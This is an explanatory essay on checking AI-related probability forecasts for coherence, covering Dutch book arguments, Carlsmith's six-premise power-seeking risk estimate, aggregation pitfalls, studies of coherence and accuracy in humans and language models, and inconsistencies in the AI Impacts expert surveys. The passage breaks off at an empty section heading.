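# Checking probability estimates for coherence in AI forecasting and expert surveys

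## The rules that probability estimates must obey, and how to check them

People who forecast the development of artificial intelligence often state their views as probabilities, such as a 50% chance that machines outperform human workers by some year or a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction. Researchers collect these estimates from surveys of AI scientists, forecasting tournaments and individual writers. Many of the events are decades away, so researchers can't yet score the forecasts against what happened, but they can already check whether the estimates are coherent. A set of probabilities is coherent when it obeys the rules of probability, so that one person could hold every estimate without contradiction.

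Coherent estimates can still be poorly calibrated or lack good grounds. Estimates are calibrated when they match how often events happen, so that, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a forecaster who announces, with no evidence, an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. The forecaster is coherent as long as they also assign a 20% chance to no landing in that time.

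Incoherence can be hard to see. Suppose a forecaster gives these four estimates about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers:

- HLMI arrives by 2040: 60%.
- AI causes a global catastrophe this century, if HLMI arrives by 2040: 20%.
- AI causes a global catastrophe this century, if HLMI does not arrive by 2040: 5%.
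- AI causes a global catastrophe this century, overall: 5%.

The four estimates are incoherent, though none looks odd by itself. Multiplying 60% by 20% gives a 12% chance that HLMI arrives by 2040 and a catastrophe occurs, yet the forecaster gives only a 5% chance to catastrophe of any kind. The worlds without HLMI by 2040 add another 40% × 5% = 2%, so the first three estimates imply a total of 14%. The forecaster has to change at least one of the four estimates, but the calculation isn't enough to determine which.

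### The checks

All the rules in the table below follow from three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. No probability is negative. A proposition that must be true has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. The last two rows also use conditional probability, written P(B given A), which is the probability of B if A occurs.

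| Check | Formula | AI estimates that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to 1 | P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) = 1 | HLMI before 2035, 30%; from 2035 to 2060, 40%; later or never, 45% |
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | A treaty limits AI training by 2030, 20%; no such treaty by 2030, 70% |
| A narrower event is never likelier than a broader one | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | An AI-assisted cyberattack blacks out a capital city, 8%; an AI-assisted attack of any kind does so, 6% |
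| A later deadline never lowers the chance | P(by 2030) ≤ P(by 2040) | AI writes a bestselling novel by 2030, 35%; by 2040, 30% |
| The chance of two events together is a product | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | A company automates its AI research, 50%; it loses control of a system, given that, 10%; both, 15% |
| An overall estimate is a weighted average of the conditional ones | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | The four estimates above |

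The sum rule applies only if the outcomes cover every possibility and do not overlap. If a questionnaire offers "before 2035" and "2035 to 2060" but not "later or never", a person's answers can be coherent and still add up to less than 100%. The deadline rule is a special case of the rule about narrower events, because if HLMI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2040.

A weighted average must lie between the smallest and largest of the numbers being averaged, so readers can quickly test an overall estimate even without the weights. In the opening example, the overall figure of 5% equals the lower of the two conditional figures. That can be right only if the chance of HLMI by 2040 is zero, but the forecaster put it at 60%. With more than two conditions, the overall estimate must still equal the sum of each conditional estimate multiplied by the chance of its condition.

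Every check assumes that terms keep the same meaning throughout. If one question is about "catastrophe" and another about "extinction", or if the deadline changes from 2070 to 2100, two estimates that seem to conflict may be for different events.

### Why the rules bind

The standard argument for obeying these rules, even when each number feels right, is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The argument treats a probability as a price, so a person who gives an event 30% should regard $30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens.

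The forecaster in the first row of the table gave 30%, 40% and 45% to HLMI arriving before 2035, from 2035 to 2060, and later or never. A bookmaker could sell this person a ticket for each outcome, paying $100 if that outcome occurs. At the forecaster's own estimates, the tickets would cost $30, $40 and $45, or $115 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster is certain to lose $15. If the three estimates had added up to 90%, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead, paying $90 for a certain $100. More generally, the Dutch book theorem shows that if betting prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses for certain. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved a converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms and the bets allowed are suitably limited.

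The usual objection to the Dutch book argument is that holding a belief is different from placing a bet. A forecaster can decline to gamble, and may never meet a bookmaker who can exploit the error. A bookmaker could also take the opposite side of the same bets and give the incoherent forecaster a certain profit. The betting scenario is even stranger for forecasts of human extinction, since no one would be left to collect. Christensen, in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), adds that even a real risk of losing money would not obviously show a fault in the person's beliefs.

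Defenders reply that the money only illustrates an inconsistency already present in the beliefs. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The forecaster above values a guaranteed $100 at $115 when it comes as three tickets, and at $100 when it comes as a banknote. Christensen argues that a degree of belief sanctions certain odds as fair, other things being equal, whether or not the believer ever bets. If a set of beliefs sanctions odds that guarantee a loss, and a person can work that out with no knowledge of the world, the defect must be in the beliefs themselves. Schwarz argues more briefly, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, by imagining someone with the same beliefs who cares only about money and meets the bookmaker. This person is certain to lose money while trying to gain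 it, and since wanting money is not a mistake about probability, the fault lies in the beliefs.

The reply still needs some link between what people believe and how they value options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument shows a defect of evaluation only if we idealise that link. Strict coherence also requires full confidence in every logical truth, including mathematical theorems that a sensible person has good reason to doubt until someone proves them. That is a weak excuse for failing the checks in the table, which only require adding a few percentages.

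### A chain of six premises

Writers on AI risk often use the product rule to estimate the probability of a series of events from the probabilities of its steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises hold. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The premises concern "APS systems", which are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

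Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. Twenty-one of them answered separately in September 2022. They then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and in May 2023 the company took the median of everyone's latest answers. The table gives both sets of estimates, with their running products.

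| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives exist to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
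| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The running products show more clearly than the totals where the two columns disagree. They are still close through the trillion-dollar disaster row, at 13.5% and 10.4%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last two rows, and the final one is largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record is little evidence of good judgment.

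Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. In May 2022 a note to the paper raised the overall estimate to above 10% but left the six printed numbers alone. Anyone who now quotes the premises beside the newer total is combining views from two dates, and the set no longer multiplies through. (Doubling the third premise to 80% would be enough to repair it.)

Carlsmith also restated the argument in two ways that can be checked against the original. The first has three premises, leaving out incentives, at 65%, 35% and 20%. The second is a positive form that gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, which sums to 1 with the 5% chance of catastrophe, as it should. The 35% corresponds to the 40% in the third row of the table, and is lower because it no longer assumes strong incentives. Since 35% must equal the weighted average 80% × 40% + 20% × x, the implied chance of the third premise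 without those incentives, x, is 15%. To one decimal place, the three-premise product is 4.6% and the six-premise product is 5.1%, although the shorter version requires less and so should be at least as likely. A gap of half a percentage point between rough numbers is only rounding, and any practical check needs a tolerance for it.

The gap is larger for the superforecasters, whose medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%, five times as high. Their estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) satisfy the deadline rule, because they gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 40% for AGI by 2070 is also compatible with their 80% for APS systems by the same year, even though it is only half as high, because the two terms have different definitions, and a system can be APS by excelling at some powerful tasks without being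 general.

### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics distrust the method itself. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* cites a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put that chance at 74%.

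Yudkowsky attributes such results to several errors. People multiply unconditional probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even those who know to use conditional probabilities don't revise their views enough, because imagining that four unlikely things have happened changes a person's views much less than watching them happen. People also forget that an outcome may be reached without passing through every stage. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages drives any product towards zero. If the correct probability for each of six stages is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80% for each gets 26%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps of the three-premise version, for a product of 77%, and thought even this was too low, partly for the same reason.

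The product rule is a theorem, so an error in the result must come from the inputs or from treating an optional stage as necessary. Yudkowsky had cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the prospects of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) as an egregious case. Kaufman replied that each probability in the estimate was already conditional and that one route to success was much more likely than the rest. He also asked for more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. Carlsmith accepts that the biases are possible. Carlsmith also accepts that the product is a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. But a shorter argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Carlsmith's estimate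 is also sensitive to its inputs, ranging from about 1% with low-end values to about 40% with high-end ones.

Reluctance to use extreme numbers can push the product up as well as down. If a forecaster thinks one step has a 0.1% chance but writes 5% because 0.1% feels overconfident, the product will be fifty times too large. The direction of the bias depends on whether the steps are likely or unlikely, and the two sides of this debate disagree about that.

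Comparing direct estimates with the products of premise estimates ought to help, but the evidence so far is limited. One of the paper's earlier reviewers, who shared the multiple-stage worry, gave six answers that multiply to 44% but an overall estimate of 65%. We would expect this gap if the worry is justified, although routes outside the premises could also explain it. Among the superforecasters who answered in isolation, 18 gave a number for every premise and for the total, and for 13 of them the total equals or nearly equals the product of their six answers. Most of those 13 probably got their totals by multiplying, in which case the totals don't independently test the chain.

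One exception is a superforecaster whose six answers multiply to 0.007%, against a stated total of 5%. This person put 5% on disempowerment and 6% on catastrophe, which suggests they read the later questions as asking for unconditional probabilities rather than conditional ones. If so, their answers don't fit the wording of the questions, but their actual view may be consistent. Another gave a total of 12% and premises that multiply to 16%. Routes outside the premises can't explain this gap, because they can only raise the total above the product.

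### Coherent people, incoherent groups

Published forecasts often summarize many people's answers, and a summary can break the rules even when every person in the group obeys them. Suppose three people each divide 100% among three possible outcomes: HLMI before 2040, HLMI from 2040 to 2080, and HLMI after 2080 or never.

| | Before 2040 | 2040 to 2080 | Later or never | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
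| Person 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Person 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

The median is the middle answer in each column, taken separately, so here it leaves out the one person who thinks that outcome likely. The arithmetic means still add up to 100%, because the average of three totals of 100% is 100%.

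Averaged estimates can break the product rule even when each person's estimates obey it. For example, one person might give a 90% chance that HLMI arrives this century and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 20% and 2%. Their chances that HLMI arrives and catastrophe follows are then 45% and 0.4%, with a mean of 22.7%. But the means of their separate answers are 55% and 26%, which multiply to only 14.3%. The difference of 8.4 percentage points is the covariance of the two answers, which measures how far people who give a high number to one question also give a high number to the other. When people who think HLMI is more likely also tend to think catastrophe is more likely if it arrives, the covariance is positive and multiplying the means gives too low a figure. Dividing the 22.7% mean by the 55% mean chance of HLMI gives 41%, a conditional estimate that fits the other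 group figures. This method weights each person's conditional answer by the chance that person gives to HLMI arriving.

The superforecasters' answers show the same effect. In September 2022, most individual totals matched the product of that person's six premises, but the median premises multiplied to 0.9% while the median total was 0.3%. By May 2023 the gap had reversed, with a product of 0.2% and a median total of 1%. Neither gap shows that any superforecaster held contradictory views.

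Some of the checks still apply to a group's medians. If every member gives HLMI by 2040 at least as high a probability as HLMI by 2030, the group's medians will be in the same order, and the same holds for any broader and narrower event. Likewise, if every member's probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 100%, the medians will too. If published medians fail one of these checks, and the same people answered both questions, at least one person must have failed it too. But when the medians for three or more outcomes don't sum to 100%, or when medians don't satisfy the multiplication rule, only the individual answers can show whether anyone made a mistake.

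## Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Coherence and accuracy are linked partly by mathematics. Accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an AI treaty by 2030 and also 60% to no such treaty. If countries sign one, the two estimates score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If they don't, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Someone who gives 50% to each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, which is better, without knowing anything more about treaties.

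Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast gets a lower (better) total score however events turn out. No other forecast can beat a coherent one in this way. The theorem holds for the Brier score and every other continuous proper scoring rule. Under a proper rule, people get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. With the Brier score, someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. According to Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, later work extended the result to continuous rules that do not simply add up the scores of separate events.

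The proof for the Brier score is geometric. It treats a set of estimates as a point with one coordinate for each event, and each possible outcome as a point whose coordinates are 0s and 1s. The total score is the squared distance between the forecast and the actual outcome. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. In the treaty example, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coherent forecasts form the line segment between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) is not on that segment, and moving it to the nearest point that is, (0.5, 0.5), brings it closer to both possible outcomes.

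The guaranteed gain is small. If the estimates for an event and its negation miss 100% by e, the gain is e²/2, which is 0.02 for a total of 120% and 0.005 for a total of 110%. Other coherent forecasts can be far worse than the incoherent one. A person who gives 99% to the treaty and 1% to no treaty will score 1.96 if countries never sign it. The guarantee also covers only the total score, not the score for each estimate. If countries do sign the treaty, cutting that estimate from 60% to 50% worsens its own score from 0.16 to 0.25, and the total falls only because the other estimate improves by more.

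### How people's estimates go wrong

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Splitting an outcome into named parts raises its judged probability, and splitting the alternatives lowers it. For example, a person might give 50% to a major AI accident by 2035 but, when asked where the first one will happen, give 20% to a power grid, 20% to a hospital, 15% to a financial market and 15% to anywhere else, for a total of 70%. The theory predicts that judgments add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities, but may not when there are three or more. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, applied the theory to physicians, using brief clinical cases to examine how they discount possibilities that a question doesn't name.

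Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), imagining different scenarios led experts to give probabilities that totaled more than 100%. A summary of the book by the investment research firm CXO Advisory lists such totals as the danger of open-mindedness. Yet the open-minded experts, whom Tetlock called foxes, were the better forecasters. Collins reports in *Expert Political judgment* that, after a surprising result, foxes revised their views about 59% as far as probability theory prescribed, while the more doctrinaire "hedgehogs" moved 19%. The more accurate group was therefore more coherent when revising its views but more prone to totals above 100%.

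Some estimates satisfy the rules but still make little sense together. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes forecasts of whether Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months or within six. Ordinary forecasters gave nearly the same chance for both periods, while superforecasters gave a clearly higher chance for the longer one. Equal figures imply no chance of a fall in months four to six, even though they don't break the deadline rule. If the risk were steady, a 20% chance over three months would mean a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance over six.

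### Calibration and how forecasters learn it

To measure calibration, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and count how many in each group came true. The groups have to be large, because even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten forecasts of 70% has only a 27% chance of seeing exactly seven come true.

Some kinds of incoherence guarantee poor calibration. If a person gives 60% to every event and 60% to its negation, exactly half of the things they rated at 60% will turn out to be true. More generally, if someone's probabilities for mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to more than 100%, those probabilities are too high on average.

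Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If half of all the events in a tournament happen, a person who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 per question. If a second person answers 90% for half the events and 10% for the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, they get a better score of 0.09. The second person can also tell likely events from unlikely ones, a skill researchers call discrimination. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports a score of 0.086 for superforecasters. Someone who always put 71% on the events that happened and 29% on those that didn't would score about the same.

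Much of the evidence on learning these skills comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of volunteers forecast about 500 events, and each year the project named the top 2% "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. The project also trained some volunteers for less than an hour a year. One course taught them to start from the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened, and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. Another taught them to build scenarios and check that the probabilities of the options added up to 100%, which is a coherence check. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and that this training is a rare exception.

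Regular scoring gave the volunteers the feedback they needed to correct themselves. The superforecasters also updated their forecasts more often than other people and made finer distinctions on the probability scale. It is hard to say how much any one habit contributed to their accuracy, because they also scored higher on intelligence tests and had more active teammates.

### Do coherent people forecast better?

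Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters also do better on laboratory tests of coherence than regular forecasters from the same tournaments and undergraduates who had never taken part. One of their two surveys included five problems that require Bayes' rule, which follows from the product and weighted-average rules. In the cancer problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The overall chance of a positive result is therefore 1% × 80% + 99% × 9.6% = 10.3%. Cancer accounts for 0.8 percentage points of that, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of cancer. The table shows how many people came within one percentage point of each correct answer.

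| Problem | Answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked engine part | 47.4% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Die and urns | 28.6% | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Breast cancer | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Cookie jars | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| HIV test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did significantly better on all five, but most of them still got three of the five wrong. Those who erred were generally as far off as anyone else. On a task about choosing which evidence to look at, superforecasters picked the informative pair 41% of the time, compared with 36% and 32% for the other groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

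The regular forecasters had no training in probability and worked alone, so the superforecasters' advantage may partly reflect what the project had taught them. The problems have known answers, so they test skill with the rules of probability, not whether someone's own forecasts are coherent.

*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It uses a questionnaire to test whether people follow the rules of coherence, including whether their probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1 and whether they give higher chances to longer periods. In three tournaments that rewarded accuracy, people who scored higher on the questionnaire also forecast better, and the score predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure in the study. Most earlier studies had found only weak links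 between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues suggest this is because participants in those studies differed too little in skill. None of this establishes that making people more coherent would make them more accurate, since care and skill with numbers would help with both.

### Repairing estimates and weighting judges

The simplest way to repair estimates that don't sum to 100% is to divide each by their total. Another is to move to the nearest coherent set, as in the theorem. The forecaster in the previous section put 30% on HLMI arriving before 2035, 40% on 2035 to 2060, and 45% on after 2060 or never. Dividing by the total gives 26.1%, 34.8% and 39.1%, while moving to the nearest coherent set subtracts five percentage points from each estimate, giving 25%, 35% and 40%. The table shows the total Brier score of each version for each of the three outcomes.

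| Estimates | Before 2035 | 2035 to 2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8525 | 0.6525 | 0.5525 |
| Rescaled | 0.8204 | 0.6465 | 0.5595 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.8450 | 0.6450 | 0.5450 |

Rescaling helps most if HLMI arrives early but makes the score worse if HLMI arrives late or never, because rescaling reduces the largest estimate the most. Moving to the nearest coherent set of estimates improves the score by 0.0075 in every case.

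Neither method accounts for which estimate is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a forecaster who puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least 1% and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent estimates are 45% for both. If the correct figures are 50% and 40%, this adjustment improves both estimates, but if they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first estimate wrong when it had been right. A person can avoid this by reviewing the reasons for each estimate and revising the one with weaker support.

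When many people answer the same question, incoherence can also help decide how much weight to give each person. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, asked each judge for extra probabilities related to the one of interest. They used the full set to adjust the judge's estimates, then weighted judges in the group average according to their incoherence. In data from two studies, this improved on a simple average by up to 30%. The method also helps with people who answer 50% when they mean "I don't know", because someone who does that for three mutually exclusive outcomes gives probabilities that total 150%. Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, needed only two extra judgments per question.

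The 30% figure is a best case, and a simple average is an easy benchmark to beat. But the method doesn't require a record of past accuracy, so it is attractive for forecasting distant events.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers can easily ask a language model thousands of related questions, so they can test it for coherence much more thoroughly than they can test people. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built an automated system for this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. GPT-4o takes questions from forecasting websites and news articles and writes logically related ones, such as the negation of a question, the combination of two, or one question on condition that another comes true. The system rejects sets of questions that lack the intended relation. The forecasting model then answers each remaining question separately, and the system applies ten coherence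 checks to the answers.

The researchers measure each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against the model. They treat its probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market with a $1 subsidy. For an event at p and its negation at q, the profit in dollars is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Estimates of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation give about $0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Estimates of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points but give nearly $0.06, because the measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. At the $0.01 threshold, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check more than half the time.

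Models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. Across all the checks, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Of the individual checks, the product rule for conditional probabilities predicted Brier scores best, with a correlation of up to 0.92. On the news questions, however, models with fewer violations of the negation check tended to have worse Brier scores. Part of the overall correlation exists because better models are better at most things. Errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38.

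Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting the forecasts with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model related questions and replaces its original answer with the coherent probability that the trader would choose. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its results on other checks. That is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score across all the related questions but not a better answer to the original one. A model can also pass several of the checks by answering 50% to every question.

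Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also found this correlation in a later paper, *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. Their measure of incoherence is equivalent to the smallest amount by which every estimate must be allowed to change to make the whole set coherent. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by incoherence, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which could have affected their accuracy scores.

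Coherence also depends heavily on how questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it received all 14 questions about a stock at once, and significantly less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Such effects may help explain why reports on recent models disagree. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two consistency checks across the possible outcomes of an event. But when Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1, with web search, related questions separately, the sum of its estimates for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points.

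FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, looks for forecasts that break no rule of probability but are implausible together. An agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. This implies that if Russia did invade such a country, there would be a 7 in 8 chance that it invaded Austria. In FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a model reviews an agent's forecasts and revises them where it finds such combinations. Across nine agents, those that needed less revision were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, but by at most 0.0031, and only four of the gains were statistically significant. The company was testing its own method on a small number of agents.

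Training for accuracy can also improve coherence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast, then applied the coherence checks from Paleka and colleagues to questions that run to 2028. Violations of the rule for the probability that two events both happen fell by 75%, but the model did worse on the negation check.

The best evidence on whether coherence itself brings accuracy comes from Yuan and colleagues, who trained a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. The second model is given a group of related questions with GPT-5.1's estimates and reasoning for each. Its training rewarded accuracy, coherence and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 test questions, it improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced coherence violations by 82% to 90%. Adjusting the original forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation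 but improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own estimates also removed every violation but made the score 4% worse.

The researchers then removed parts of their method to see which mattered. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the accuracy gain fell to 2.7%. Without the reward for coherence, far more coherence violations remained, but the gain was 9.7%, statistically indistinguishable from the full method's. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to weigh the reasons behind the forecasts, and the reward for coherence added no measurable accuracy.

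## Inconsistent answers in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2025

The best-known expert forecasts about AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, led by Katja Grace. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. In total, 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two of the same venues.

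Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, and many came in several versions. Random groups this large should have similar mixes of opinion, so a wide gap between the answers to two versions must come from the questions. The gap doesn't show that any one person contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions.

For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and 206 of 2,752 people broke the deadline rule in at least one set by giving a lower probability for a later year. (The number is 196 in another passage of the paper.) Some of these people also gave sets of probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, which suggests that they were dividing the probability among three periods instead of giving a running total. Grace and colleagues removed these answers before calculating the published forecasts.

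### Tasks and occupations

The largest inconsistency is in forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything. One group of respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents in both groups were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

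| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a complex task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that are better at every task are also better at every occupation. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would then imply full automation of labor (FAOL), so HLMI could not be more probable than FAOL by any given date. In the surveys, however, the 50% date for HLMI is 69 to 104 years earlier than the 50% date for FAOL.

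*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap between HLMI and FAOL also appears in the raw answers. Among people asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. The exact FAOL date of 2116 is much less reliable. Grace and colleagues calculated it by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, but half of the respondents had considered no date later than 2073.

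Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning the difference in wording changed the answers. But the questions also differed in other ways.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That makes the HLMI forecast conditional and the FAOL forecast unconditional, so some gap between them would be coherent. But respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption to produce a gap this large. On Adamczewski's figures for the original method, FAOL reaches a 20% chance in 2051, when HLMI is already above 50%. If HLMI implies FAOL, the chance of avoiding a disruption, multiplied by more than 50%, can't exceed 20%. Someone with both views would therefore have to think there was less than a 40% chance of science continuing undisturbed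 until 2051. It seems unlikely that many respondents had such a setback in mind.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before forecasting FAOL, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. But the dates for single occupations were already late. The group forecasts put surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI, although HLMI should cover everything that either of them does.

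This suggests that many respondents understood "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts intended, perhaps as something short and well specified, or that they thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have ignored the instruction not to consider adoption. Even a specialist review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question explicitly excludes deployment. If respondents made the same mistake, they were forecasting two different events, and their dates don't conflict.

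The survey can't separate these explanations. AI Impacts could test them by giving the disruption instruction to a random half of the FAOL group, moving the occupation questions to the end, or asking some respondents about both milestones.

Respondents to the same survey also said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a rougher estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because no one knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

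### Years and probabilities

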